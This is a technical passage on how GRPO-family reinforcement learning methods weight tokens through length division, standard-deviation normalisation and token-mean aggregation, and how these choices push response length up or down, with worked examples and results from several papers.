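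Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias has little effect in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance, but they consider it serious once whole-response clipping upsets that balance. The total weights do balance, but under the formula this doesn't cancel the length pressures, as the example group shows.

Dividing by length also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose all answers to one prompt have 100 tokens and all answers to another have 1,000. The division scales all answers to the same prompt equally, but relative to the policy gradient, GRPO gives the second prompt a tenth of the weight of the first. If harder questions need longer answers, the division reduces their share of the update.

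### The opening words that all responses share

Answers to the same prompt often begin with the same words. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the ACL conference, examine what unequal weights do to these tokens. If several responses share an opening, each of its tokens has the same preceding text in all of them and therefore the same gradient. The update multiplies that gradient by the sum of the responses' weighted advantages:

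$$W = \sum_i \omega_i A_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is everything in the token's effective weight except the advantage. If $\omega_i is the same for every response and they all share the opening, $W$ is proportional to the sum of the advantages, which is zero. The shared tokens then get no net update, which makes sense because an opening common to all responses can't explain why some succeeded.

With length division, the terms no longer cancel. If all four responses in the example group begin with the same word, its total weight is

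$$\frac{1}{1{,}200} + \frac{1}{1{,}200} - \frac{1}{400} - \frac{1}{4{,}000} = -\frac{13}{12{,}000}$$

GRPO makes this word less likely, and pushes on it harder than on any single token of A. The penalty comes almost entirely from C, the short wrong answer. Early tokens matter more than most because all later tokens depend on them.

Short responses have a disproportionate influence on the opening, and the direction depends on whether their advantages are positive or negative. Fontana and colleagues describe the result as an implicit preference for shorter outputs because of the short responses with positive advantages, but in the example those with negative advantages have the larger effect. The sign of the net effect again depends on which responses are short.

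They also call the push a systematic bias, which is too strong in general. Suppose the usual opening word has a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it. In about 66% of groups of four, every response begins with that word, and the net push on it is usually not zero. In the other groups, at least one response begins differently. The gradient for a rare word is larger, and on average the updates from these groups exactly offset the updates from the groups where every response begins with the usual word. In this case, length division adds noise to the opening but no bias. A bias remains if the opening affects what follows, for instance when one opening usually leads to a quick wrong guess.

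Fontana and colleagues put ten group-based methods into a common formula. Five of them, including the version of GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2, divide each response's loss by its length. Three divide by the total number of tokens, and two, including Dr. GRPO, do neither.

The same analysis shows why the logged loss doesn't reveal the length pressure. At the first step after sampling, all probability ratios are 1, so each response contributes its advantage times its token count, divided by the normalizer. With length division, the token count cancels and the advantages sum to zero, so the policy loss is zero for every group, whatever the lengths and rewards. With a constant normalizer, the objective is proportional to $\sum_i A_i |o_i|$. For the example group, with rewards minus their mean as the advantages, the average of $A_i |o_i|$ is −62.5, which is the covariance of length and reward with each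 response weighted equally. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the loss is a poor measure of progress because it reflects length statistics. Those statistics are useful for studying length, and length division removes them from the loss.

### Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from the training split of MATH, a set of competition problems. They used the R1 template, which asks the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no length or format term. They evaluated the models on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

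Response length rose with reward under both algorithms, but only under GRPO did it keep rising when the reward gains slowed. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no numbers for the differences in length.

The shorter wrong answers fit the argument well. Length also rises under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, so length division can't be the only cause of growth. Its share of the growth under GRPO is harder to determine, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object to that division because it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. If hard questions have longer answers, removing this division could affect average length too. Separating the two effects would take two further runs, each with only one of the divisions removed.

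Removing a division by several hundred makes the gradients much larger unless a constant replaces it, but this is a less serious concern because AdamW, the usual optimizer for such runs, divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number therefore leaves AdamW's updates unchanged, provided there is no KL penalty and the small constant that prevents division by zero is negligible. AdamW does not undo the change in the relative weights of tokens, which is the subject of the argument.

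A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning did little for the original model, so Liu and colleagues first pretrained it further on mathematical text. With GRPO, accuracy and response length then increased together, which they warn could be mistaken for long reasoning emerging after mathematical pretraining. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the increase in length. The result extends the finding to another model family, but the two algorithms again differ in both divisions.

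The paper's best-known accuracy figure, 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. It shows that the method works without length division. The benchmark table has no matching GRPO run, so the figure can't show how much the division lowers accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports the argument less than one might expect. On 500 MATH questions, the base model's correct answers averaged 621 characters and its wrong answers 1,039, and training made both about eight times as long. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards, so the relative gap didn't widen, although the argument implies it should.

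This isn't a decisive test, because training changed which questions the model answered correctly. If it learned to solve harder questions that need long answers, the average correct answer would get longer even if the model gave shorter answers to every question it could already solve. The averages also exclude responses that hit the length limit. Still, length division by itself pushes correct answers to be shorter, so something else must have caused the eightfold increase in their length.

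### The same division in PPO code

Other researchers had already reproduced the growth in length with PPO, which might suggest that GRPO's formula isn't responsible. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by response length:

| Implementation | What it is | Divides by response length |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | General training library | Yes |
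| OpenRLHF | General training library | Yes |
| verl | General training library | Yes |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reproduction of R1-Zero-like training | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reproduction of R1-Zero-like training | Yes |

A short helper function does the division by computing a masked mean. The mask marks which positions in a padded row of tokens belong to the response. The function adds up the losses at those positions and divides the sum by the number of marked positions, which is the response's length. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

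They suspect that the habit of dividing by length comes from pretraining, where software packs text into rows of a fixed length. Averaging over a row then divides by a constant and keeps the numbers in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by a length that varies between responses. The practice is older than GRPO, so switching from GRPO to PPO in one of these libraries would not have removed the division.

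Liu and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the code and the PPO formula. That is true of the formula they use, a plain sum over tokens, but *DeepSeekMath* includes the division in its PPO formula. The audit also covers the libraries only as they were in March 2025, and a library's aggregation rule can change with a version or a setting. Still, the audit establishes that a reader can't tell from an algorithm's name which denominator a run used.

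### Tests that keep the standard deviation

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* offers a cleaner comparison in one respect, because its GRPO and token-mean baselines both divide advantages by the group's standard deviation and differ only in loss aggregation. They also make one parameter update per batch of responses, so ratio clipping doesn't affect the comparison. However, the token-mean baseline divides the loss by the group's total number of tokens, so it isn't the plain policy gradient either.

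The paper's normalized length gap is the mean length of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, divided by the overall mean length. This is close to the predicted quantity, except that it pools different prompts. The paper attributes the large negative gap on Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO's aggregation to insufficient suppression of long wrong answers. Training was also unstable. DRPO, a method that averages a response's log-probabilities over its length, had the same two problems. Since DRPO is otherwise quite different from GRPO, this suggests that the length division they share is the cause, although DRPO also deliberately favours short correct answers.

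Both methods trained stably on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. The paper explains the difference by how much response lengths vary. It measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the first ten training steps:

| Model | All responses | Within a prompt | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
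| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The two models' response lengths varied about equally between prompts, but the base model's varied more than twice as much within a prompt. Inverse-length weights differ more when lengths do, so the formula above also predicts the largest effects for the base model. The table doesn't separate correct from wrong responses, so it can't show whether the average length should rise or fall.

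The 8,000-token limit on the base model's responses widens the gap regardless of the loss used, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer is both long and wrong. Repeating the measurement within each prompt and without truncated responses would show how much of the gap remains.

Another experiment in the paper excluded the longer responses from training, rather than only reducing the penalty on long wrong ones. It used Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which tries to shorten responses by training only on the shortest ones in each group. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the 8 shortest. On both models, average length rose above that of a token-mean run without filtering. The researchers suggest that the model could no longer learn from its long mistakes. The filter also removes the reward for long correct answers, which should shorten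 responses, so the result fits the view that penalties on long wrong answers hold length down. However, the experiment failed to reproduce the original work, which reported shorter responses.

Early in those runs, GFPO seemed to work because the software computed average length after discarding the longest responses. A length log needs to cover every response the model produced, including those left out of the loss.

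The paper also gives reasons not to attribute every length trend to the aggregation rule. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, responses became shorter when the trainer generated answers to 512 prompts at a time and updated on 32 at a time. They became longer when both numbers were 64. The paper suggests that the mismatch between the model that wrote the responses and the model being updated contributed to the instability. Token-mean aggregation also doesn't guarantee short answers. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 under that rule, with 19.5% accuracy. The best run with an explicit length penalty reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

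### Training only on correct or only on wrong answers

Training on only correct or only wrong answers isolates the effect of length division on each. With length division, training only on correct answers should favour short responses, and training only on wrong answers should favour long ones. With equal weights, both should change the average length in the same direction, to first order, because raising all correct answers equally and lowering all wrong answers equally both move probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

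Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and show the lengths for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its responses became steadily shorter with updates from correct answers only, and longer with updates from wrong answers only.

They also kept both kinds of response but, on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, multiplied the advantages of either the correct or the wrong ones by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. More weight on correct responses made outputs shorter, and more weight on wrong ones made them longer. Doubling the advantages of correct responses had much the same effect as halving those of wrong ones, so the ratio between the two mattered more than their absolute size.

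Length division predicts this pattern, but Tang and colleagues explain it without mentioning the loss denominator. In their account, reinforcing correct answers favours the most efficient route to a solution, while penalizing wrong ones suppresses particular tokens without rewarding brevity. Their measurements support such a difference, since training on correct answers quickly made the model's choices less varied, while training on wrong answers kept them varied. In extreme cases, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when trained only on correct answers, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. Their comparison run with both kinds of response used DAPO, a GRPO variant that divides by the total number of tokens. If the runs with only one kind used the same rule, dividing each response's loss by its length can't have caused the pattern.

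Mu and colleagues had found that training on wrong answers alone could rival ordinary training. To check directly whether the length bias had affected this comparison, they repeated their one-sided runs without length division. In each run, they computed advantages for the full group as usual, then deleted either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. The first runs used standard GRPO, and the repeats used the variant that Liu and colleagues propose.

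They report accuracy instead of response length. The scores still contain an indirect clue, because the evaluation includes a version with output limited to 8,192 tokens, and a model that writes long answers should lose more accuracy under that limit. The table gives percentages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and the loss from the limit on a second competition set, AMC 2023:

| Loss | Updates from | AIME | AIME with limit | Points lost | Points lost on AMC |
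|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Wrong answers | 34.95 | 29.69 | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Standard GRPO | Correct answers | 34.01 | 30.26 | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Length bias removed | Wrong answers | 33.18 | 28.28 | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Length bias removed | Correct answers | 33.65 | 29.95 | 3.70 | 2.56 |

With standard GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers lost 1.51 points more accuracy under the limit on AIME than the model trained on correct answers, and 2.35 points more on AMC. Without the length bias, the differences were 1.20 and 1.68 points. If lost accuracy is a fair proxy for length, length division accounts for only about 20% to 30% of the difference between the two kinds of training. These shares are rough because the changes are small, AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, and accuracy under a limit is an imprecise substitute for counting tokens.

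## Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation

GRPO also divides every advantage in a group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All responses to a prompt share this divisor, so the division doesn't change how the advantages of long and short responses to that prompt compare. It can affect length only indirectly, by changing the relative weight of prompts and how much small differences in reward count relative to large ones. With a plain 0/1 reward, only the balance between prompts changes, and at common group sizes the change is modest. When the reward includes a small length penalty or format bonus, the division can give that term as much influence as correctness.

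### How the division reweights prompts

Take a 0/1 reward, a success rate of $p$ on one prompt, and a loss that doesn't divide by length. The reward's variance is $p(1-p)$. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and GRPO's average update for the prompt is the gradient of $p$ divided by this number. The chain rule shows which function has that gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}\, \nabla_\theta\, p = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

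In large groups, GRPO therefore does gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO does gradient ascent on the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick (2026) credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and extend it to the small groups used in practice.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. This increases the relative weight of prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their updates are still smaller than those for prompts solved half the time, because the gradient of $p$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, where each prompt has one adjustable log-odds, the update for a prompt solved 5% of the time is 19% as large as for one solved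 half the time under Dr. GRPO, and 44% as large under GRPO.

For a single sampled group with $k$ correct responses out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct response has the advantage $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each wrong one $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Multiplying each response's score $S_i$, the gradient of its log-probability, by its advantage and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i S_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\left(\bar{S}_+ - \bar{S}_-\right) = \sigma\left(\bar{S}_+ - \bar{S}_-\right)$$

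Here $\bar{S}_+$ and $\bar{S}_-$ are the mean scores of the correct and wrong responses. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$, but the direction is the same.

The length pressure follows the same pattern. With the natural-gradient step used earlier, the pressure without the division is $\sigma^2$ times the gap in mean length between correct and wrong responses. With the division, it is $\sigma$ times that gap. In the four-response group, the division doubles the pressure from −62.5 to −125.

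Reweighting prompts can reverse the total length pressure, as an earlier example showed, but here the outcome also depends on the group size. Suppose a model solves one prompt half the time, and its correct answers are 100 tokens shorter than its wrong ones. It solves a second prompt 5% of the time, and there the correct answers are 300 tokens longer. The expected pressures, leaving out a constant factor in the first row, are:

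| Rule | Even prompt | Hard prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | −25 | +14.25 | −10.75 |
| Division, very large groups | −50 | +65.4 | +15.4 |
| Division, groups of 8 | −46.4 | +35.2 | −11.2 |

Only the signs are comparable between rows. In very large groups, the division makes responses longer overall, although the rewards and the responses are the same. In groups of 8 it does not have this effect, because about 66% of the hard prompt's groups contain no correct answer and produce no update. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the sum is positive, so the division again makes responses longer.

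This example is invented, but the effect of group size also appears in real difficulty data. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics data set that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. They calculated how much of the total update comes from problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of 8, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

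The lengths of answers to extreme prompts gain influence by the same proportions. If hard prompts have long answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest, their correct and wrong answers may also differ greatly in token count, so even a small extra weight could matter. In standard GRPO, the division by response length partly offsets this. The formula alone doesn't determine the sign of the net effect. The Dr. GRPO runs don't establish it either, because they removed both divisions at once.

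### Whether the weighting is an error

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a bias, while Bay and Yearick call it a modelling choice. The arcsine function is a standard statistical tool for success rates because an estimate of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ from a fixed number of trials has nearly the same variance whatever $p$ is. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so they differ only in which prompts training improves first, or which it sacrifices if the model can't solve them all.

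For 0/1 rewards, the defence holds up well, even with small groups. The average of $\sigma$ over all possible groups depends only on $p$ and $G$, so the expected update is still the gradient of some function of the success rate, though no longer exactly the arcsine. The weighting is an error only if the developer's goal is to maximize the average success rate.

Bay and Yearick's simulation also suggests that the division helps. They trained 6,000 simulated prompts, each with a single adjustable success probability, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of that gap may come from larger steps, since dividing by a number no larger than 0.5 at least doubles every update unless the learning rate compensates. The simulation doesn't generate text, so it can't show how the division affects length.

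The defence doesn't apply to graded rewards, which Bay and Yearick don't cover. The success rate determines the standard deviation when the reward is 0 or 1, but two prompts with the same mean graded reward can have very different standard deviations, so the derivation above no longer gives an objective.

Advantages can still be inaccurate after the division is removed. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a response's advantage with the value it would have if the trainer knew the true success rate. The comparison covers only mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong responses, because other groups produce no update. Suppose the true success rate is 5% and the group has 8 responses. A mixed group contains at least one correct response, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. A correct response then has an advantage of at most 0.875 instead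 of 0.95. With division by the standard deviation, the advantage is still too low, at most 2.65 instead of the 4.36 that the true rate would give.

Yang and colleagues show that, for groups of 2 to 8 answers and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advantage is too low in more than 63% of mixed groups from prompts with a success rate below one half. When the success rate is below one eighth, the advantage is too low in every mixed group. On easy prompts the error is reversed, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

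However, this bias exists only if we leave out the groups with identical rewards. Over all groups, as Yang and colleagues note, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, and the average update without the division still follows the policy gradient. A trainer that replaces uniform groups with groups from new prompts also keeps the prompts' relative weights, because prompts that seldom produce mixed groups appear less often. The weights change if the trainer instead resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group.

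Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's recent success rate and uses it to put more weight on hard prompts and less on easy ones. They report higher accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Like dividing by the standard deviation, the correction changes how much each prompt counts, so it could also change average length indirectly.

### How a small length penalty becomes a large one

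The division has a stronger effect when a reward contains a length term. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct, and the reward subtracts 0.01 for every 100 tokens beyond the first 100:

| Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Reward with tenfold penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | +0.015 | +1.34 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| 200 | 0.99 | +0.005 | +0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
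| 300 | 0.98 | −0.005 | −0.45 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.97 | −0.015 | −1.34 | 0.7 | −1.34 |

The rewards differ by at most 0.03, but the advantages are as large as those for correct and wrong answers in the earlier example group. Making the penalty ten times larger changes nothing, because the deviations and the standard deviation both grow tenfold. In general, if all the responses are correct and the penalty is $k$ per token, the length pressure is

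$$\frac{\text{Cov}(L,\, 1-kL)}{\text{std}(1-kL)} = \frac{-k\,\text{Var}(L)}{k\,\text{std}(L)} = -\,\text{std}(L)$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty coefficient, so the pressure in this group is −111.8 for either penalty. Without the division, it would be −1.25 for the small penalty and −12.5 for the large one.

The cancellation is complete only when all the responses are equally correct. If the same small penalty applied to responses A to D, two of them correct and two wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.51 instead of 0.011. After the division, the penalty per token would then be about 46 times weaker than in the all-correct group. The same coefficient therefore creates very different incentives in different groups, and its average effect grows as the model improves and more groups become entirely correct. Without a length term, entirely correct groups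 would produce no update. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, groups with no correct response also train the model to write shorter responses.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found this problem while trying to shorten a model's reasoning. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and $1 - \alpha f$ for a correct one, where $f$ rises from 0 to 1 with the response's length relative to other correct responses to the same prompt. $\alpha$ is supposed to control how strongly the model favours short responses.

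They consider a prompt whose responses are all correct, with rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

This is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, for any $\alpha$ above zero. The specific value comes from the even spread of lengths, but $\alpha$ also cancels for any other distribution of lengths.

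For this reason, their main runs didn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems with 8 responses per problem. Without that division, $\alpha$ worked as intended, with larger values saving more tokens but lowering accuracy more. On MATH problems, $\alpha = 0.1$ shortened the 7B model's reasoning from about 4,000 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%.

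When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a drop in length too large for the model to adapt to. Their runs without the division support this explanation, because the largest setting, $\alpha = 0.4$, also shortened responses quickly and reduced accuracy the most. Restoring the division also changes the weights of mixed groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation, but the change in prompt weights alone doesn't clearly explain such a steep fall in length.

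Responses also got shorter with $\alpha = 0$, when the reward had no length term. Arora and Zanette suggest this happened because the models had never been through reinforcement learning before, or because the problems were too easy. The loss may also have contributed, because they built their code on OpenRLHF, one of the libraries that Liu and colleagues found to divide by response length.

### Long responses from a small format reward

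Length can change in this way even if the small reward is unrelated to length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model gets 0.1 for putting its final expression in the right format and another 0.9 if the expression is correct.

Their main runs used GRPO without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the division, on puzzles with three or four numbers and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. In their plots, response length increased faster and stayed higher than without the division. They saw the same effect in a Llama model.

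Early in training the model almost never solves a puzzle, so the rewards in most groups are only 0 or 0.1. Their standard deviation can't exceed 0.05, so dividing by it makes the advantages at least 20 times larger. The factor is 20 for an evenly split group and about 41 for a group with one well-formatted response in 16, although Park and colleagues describe 20 as the maximum. The division removes the distinction between a format reward of 0.1 and a full reward of 1, just as it removes the effect of a length penalty's size.

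To find out which updates made responses longer, Park and colleagues ran two more versions with the division. One set all negative advantages to zero, and the other set all positive advantages to zero:

| Run | Response length |
|---|---|
| No division | Lower |
| Division, all advantages | Rises faster and stays higher |
| Division, positive advantages only | Follows the run without division |
| Division, negative advantages only | Follows the run with division |

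They conclude that negative updates are the only cause of the initial growth. In their explanation, a negative update makes every token of a response less likely, including the special token that ends it. Once that token is unlikely enough, the model keeps writing after giving its answer. Tang and colleagues also saw responses grow when they trained only on wrong answers.

The two runs are good evidence that negative advantages matter, but they don't fully explain the role of the division. In all the runs, the reward rose to 0.1 at the same pace over the first 25 steps. If the division had only made every step 20 times larger, the reward should have risen faster with it. An optimizer such as AdamW would also cancel a uniform enlargement. That leaves a change in relative weights. Without the division, a rare group with a correct answer counts far more than a group that differs only in format,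 and the penalty for drifting from the reference model is stronger relative to the format reward. A run with only negative advantages and no division would show whether those updates lengthen responses by themselves.

The longer responses didn't make the small model more accurate. Its average accuracy at the end of training was 0.60 with the division and 0.85 without it. Park and colleagues conclude that the division generally hurts performance, but the 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 with it and 0.84 without it.

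### Normalizing each reward separately

When there are several rewards, GRPO adds them up before dividing by the standard deviation of the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that for uncorrelated rewards in a large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. A reward that varies a lot therefore dominates the update. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length penalty has one of 0.01, the penalty's correlation with the advantage is about 0.02. In a group whose responses are all correct, only the penalty varies, so its correlation is 1.

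Their method, Multi-Objective GRPO or MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group first and adds up the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r}_j)}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r}_j)}$$

With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its scale.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the results with the original model's translations. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the scores were:

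| Method | Accuracy reward | Readability reward | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had the same problem in a milder form. The imbalance therefore doesn't depend on that division, because a reward that varies widely also dominates a plain sum. In a simpler test with 50 possible actions and three rewards of very different variance, both GRPO and Dr. GRPO failed to learn the low-variance rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

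Normalizing a length penalty separately stops its influence from depending on how much correctness varies, but it also makes the penalty's coefficient irrelevant in every group, not only in groups where correctness is uniform. Ichihara and colleagues count this as an advantage, since nobody has to tune the scales. It would be a drawback for a developer who chose a tiny penalty to break ties between correct answers.

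Adding any length penalty to the example group shows how much correctness can lose:

| Response | Tokens | From correctness | From length | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 300 | +1 | +0.37 | +1.37 |
| B (correct) | 300 | +1 | +0.37 | +1.37 |
| C (wrong) | 100 | −1 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| D (wrong) | 1,000 | −1 | −1.68 | −2.68 |

The penalty for C's wrong answer almost disappears because the response is short. The length pressure is −467, compared with −125 for GRPO without a length penalty. In a group of correct answers, MO-GRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO, so it doesn't solve Arora and Zanette's problem either.

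Multiplying each reward by a chosen weight after normalizing it, instead of before, would restore control over how much that reward affects the advantages. A weight of 0.1 on length would reduce the advantages of ±1.34 in the all-correct group to ±0.134. Any later division by that group's standard deviation would undo that reduction.

*GDPO* (2026) gives a different reason for normalizing rewards separately, which is that adding them first destroys information. For example, if two responses can each earn two 0/1 rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same pair of normalized advantages as totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and, as Wang and colleagues describe, normalizes again over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026) makes the related objection that two responses with the same total get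 the same advantage even if one is better on one reward and worse on another. This isn't a defect if the developer really does value a point of brevity as much as a point of correctness.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalization still implicitly weights the rewards, and that conflicting rewards still interfere in the same update. In MO-GRPO, the standard deviations determine how much each token counts relative to correctness, so this weight changes whenever the spread of lengths in a group changes. If four correct responses have 300, 301, 302 and 303 tokens, their length advantages are the same as for 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, but the implied penalty per token is 100 times as large. Dropping the standard deviation and adding the rewards with fixed weights keeps the value of a token relative to correctness constant, but requires tuning the weights by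 hand.

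## Averaging over all tokens or dividing by a constant

When each response's loss is not divided by its own length, the summed loss is usually divided by either the total number of sampled tokens or a fixed constant. Dividing by a constant adds no length incentive beyond any in the reward, because the expected update is still proportional to the policy gradient. Dividing by the token total has nearly the same effect when the total covers many responses, but not when it covers one small group. Some researchers object that both rules give long wrong answers too much influence. Their experiments suggest that this can make training less stable, but not that it biases the gradient.

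### The two rules in the example group

*DAPO* (2025), a report on training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in mathematics, uses token-mean aggregation. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues propose, uses constant-normalizer aggregation. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the clipped loss term of one token and $N$ for the number of tokens in the group, the two objectives are

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} \ell_{i,t}\Big], \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{const}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{GM}\sum_{i,t} \ell_{i,t}\Big]$$

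Liu and colleagues use the token limit as $M$ and note that other constants change only the size of the gradient. If a run raises its token limit in stages and $M$ rises with it, the change in $M$ affects only the step size.

For the example group, with advantages of +1 and −1 and $M = 1{,}000$, the weights are:

| Rule | Token of A or B | Token of C | Token of D | All correct tokens | All wrong tokens |
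|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | +1/1,200 | −1/400 | −1/4,000 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Token-mean | +1/1,700 | −1/1,700 | −1/1,700 | +0.35 | −0.65 |
| Constant | +1/4,000 | −1/4,000 | −1/4,000 | +0.15 | −0.28 |

Token-mean aggregation and division by a constant both give every token in the group the same weight. Tokens in wrong responses outnumber those in correct responses by 1,100 to 600, so the negative weights add up to almost twice the positive ones. Response D accounts for 59% of the total weight, compared with 25% under sequence-mean aggregation.

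Within this one group, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. Their directions can differ when the trainer combines several groups, because token-mean uses a different denominator for each group.

### How token-mean still depends on sampled length

Under token-mean, a long response increases its own denominator, so every token has less weight in a group that contains D than in one that contains C instead. Over many groups, a token of D therefore gets a smaller average penalty than a token of C. When the average covers only one response, token-mean is the same as dividing by that response's length.

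With the natural-gradient step used earlier and no division by the standard deviation, one sampled group changes the mean length in proportion to

$$\frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, L_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{group}}(L, R)}{\bar{L}_{\text{group}}}$$

Dividing by a constant averages the covariance over groups. Token-mean aggregation first divides each group's covariance by that group's mean length, which gives more weight to groups with short responses.

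To see how much this matters, suppose the model produces A, B, C and D with equal probability and the trainer samples groups of different sizes. The table gives the expected change in mean length for each percentage point gained in success rate:

| Rule | Tokens per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | +2.1 |
| Token-mean, groups of 2 | −0.1 |
| Token-mean, groups of 4 | −1.1 |
| Token-mean, groups of 8 | −1.8 |
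| Constant | −2.5 |

In groups of two, a correct response is paired equally often with C and with D. Pairs with D favour shorter responses 3.5 times as strongly as pairs with C favour longer ones, but they also have 3.25 times as many tokens, so the two effects nearly cancel after averaging over all tokens. Token totals vary less in larger groups, so the result approaches that of dividing by a constant.

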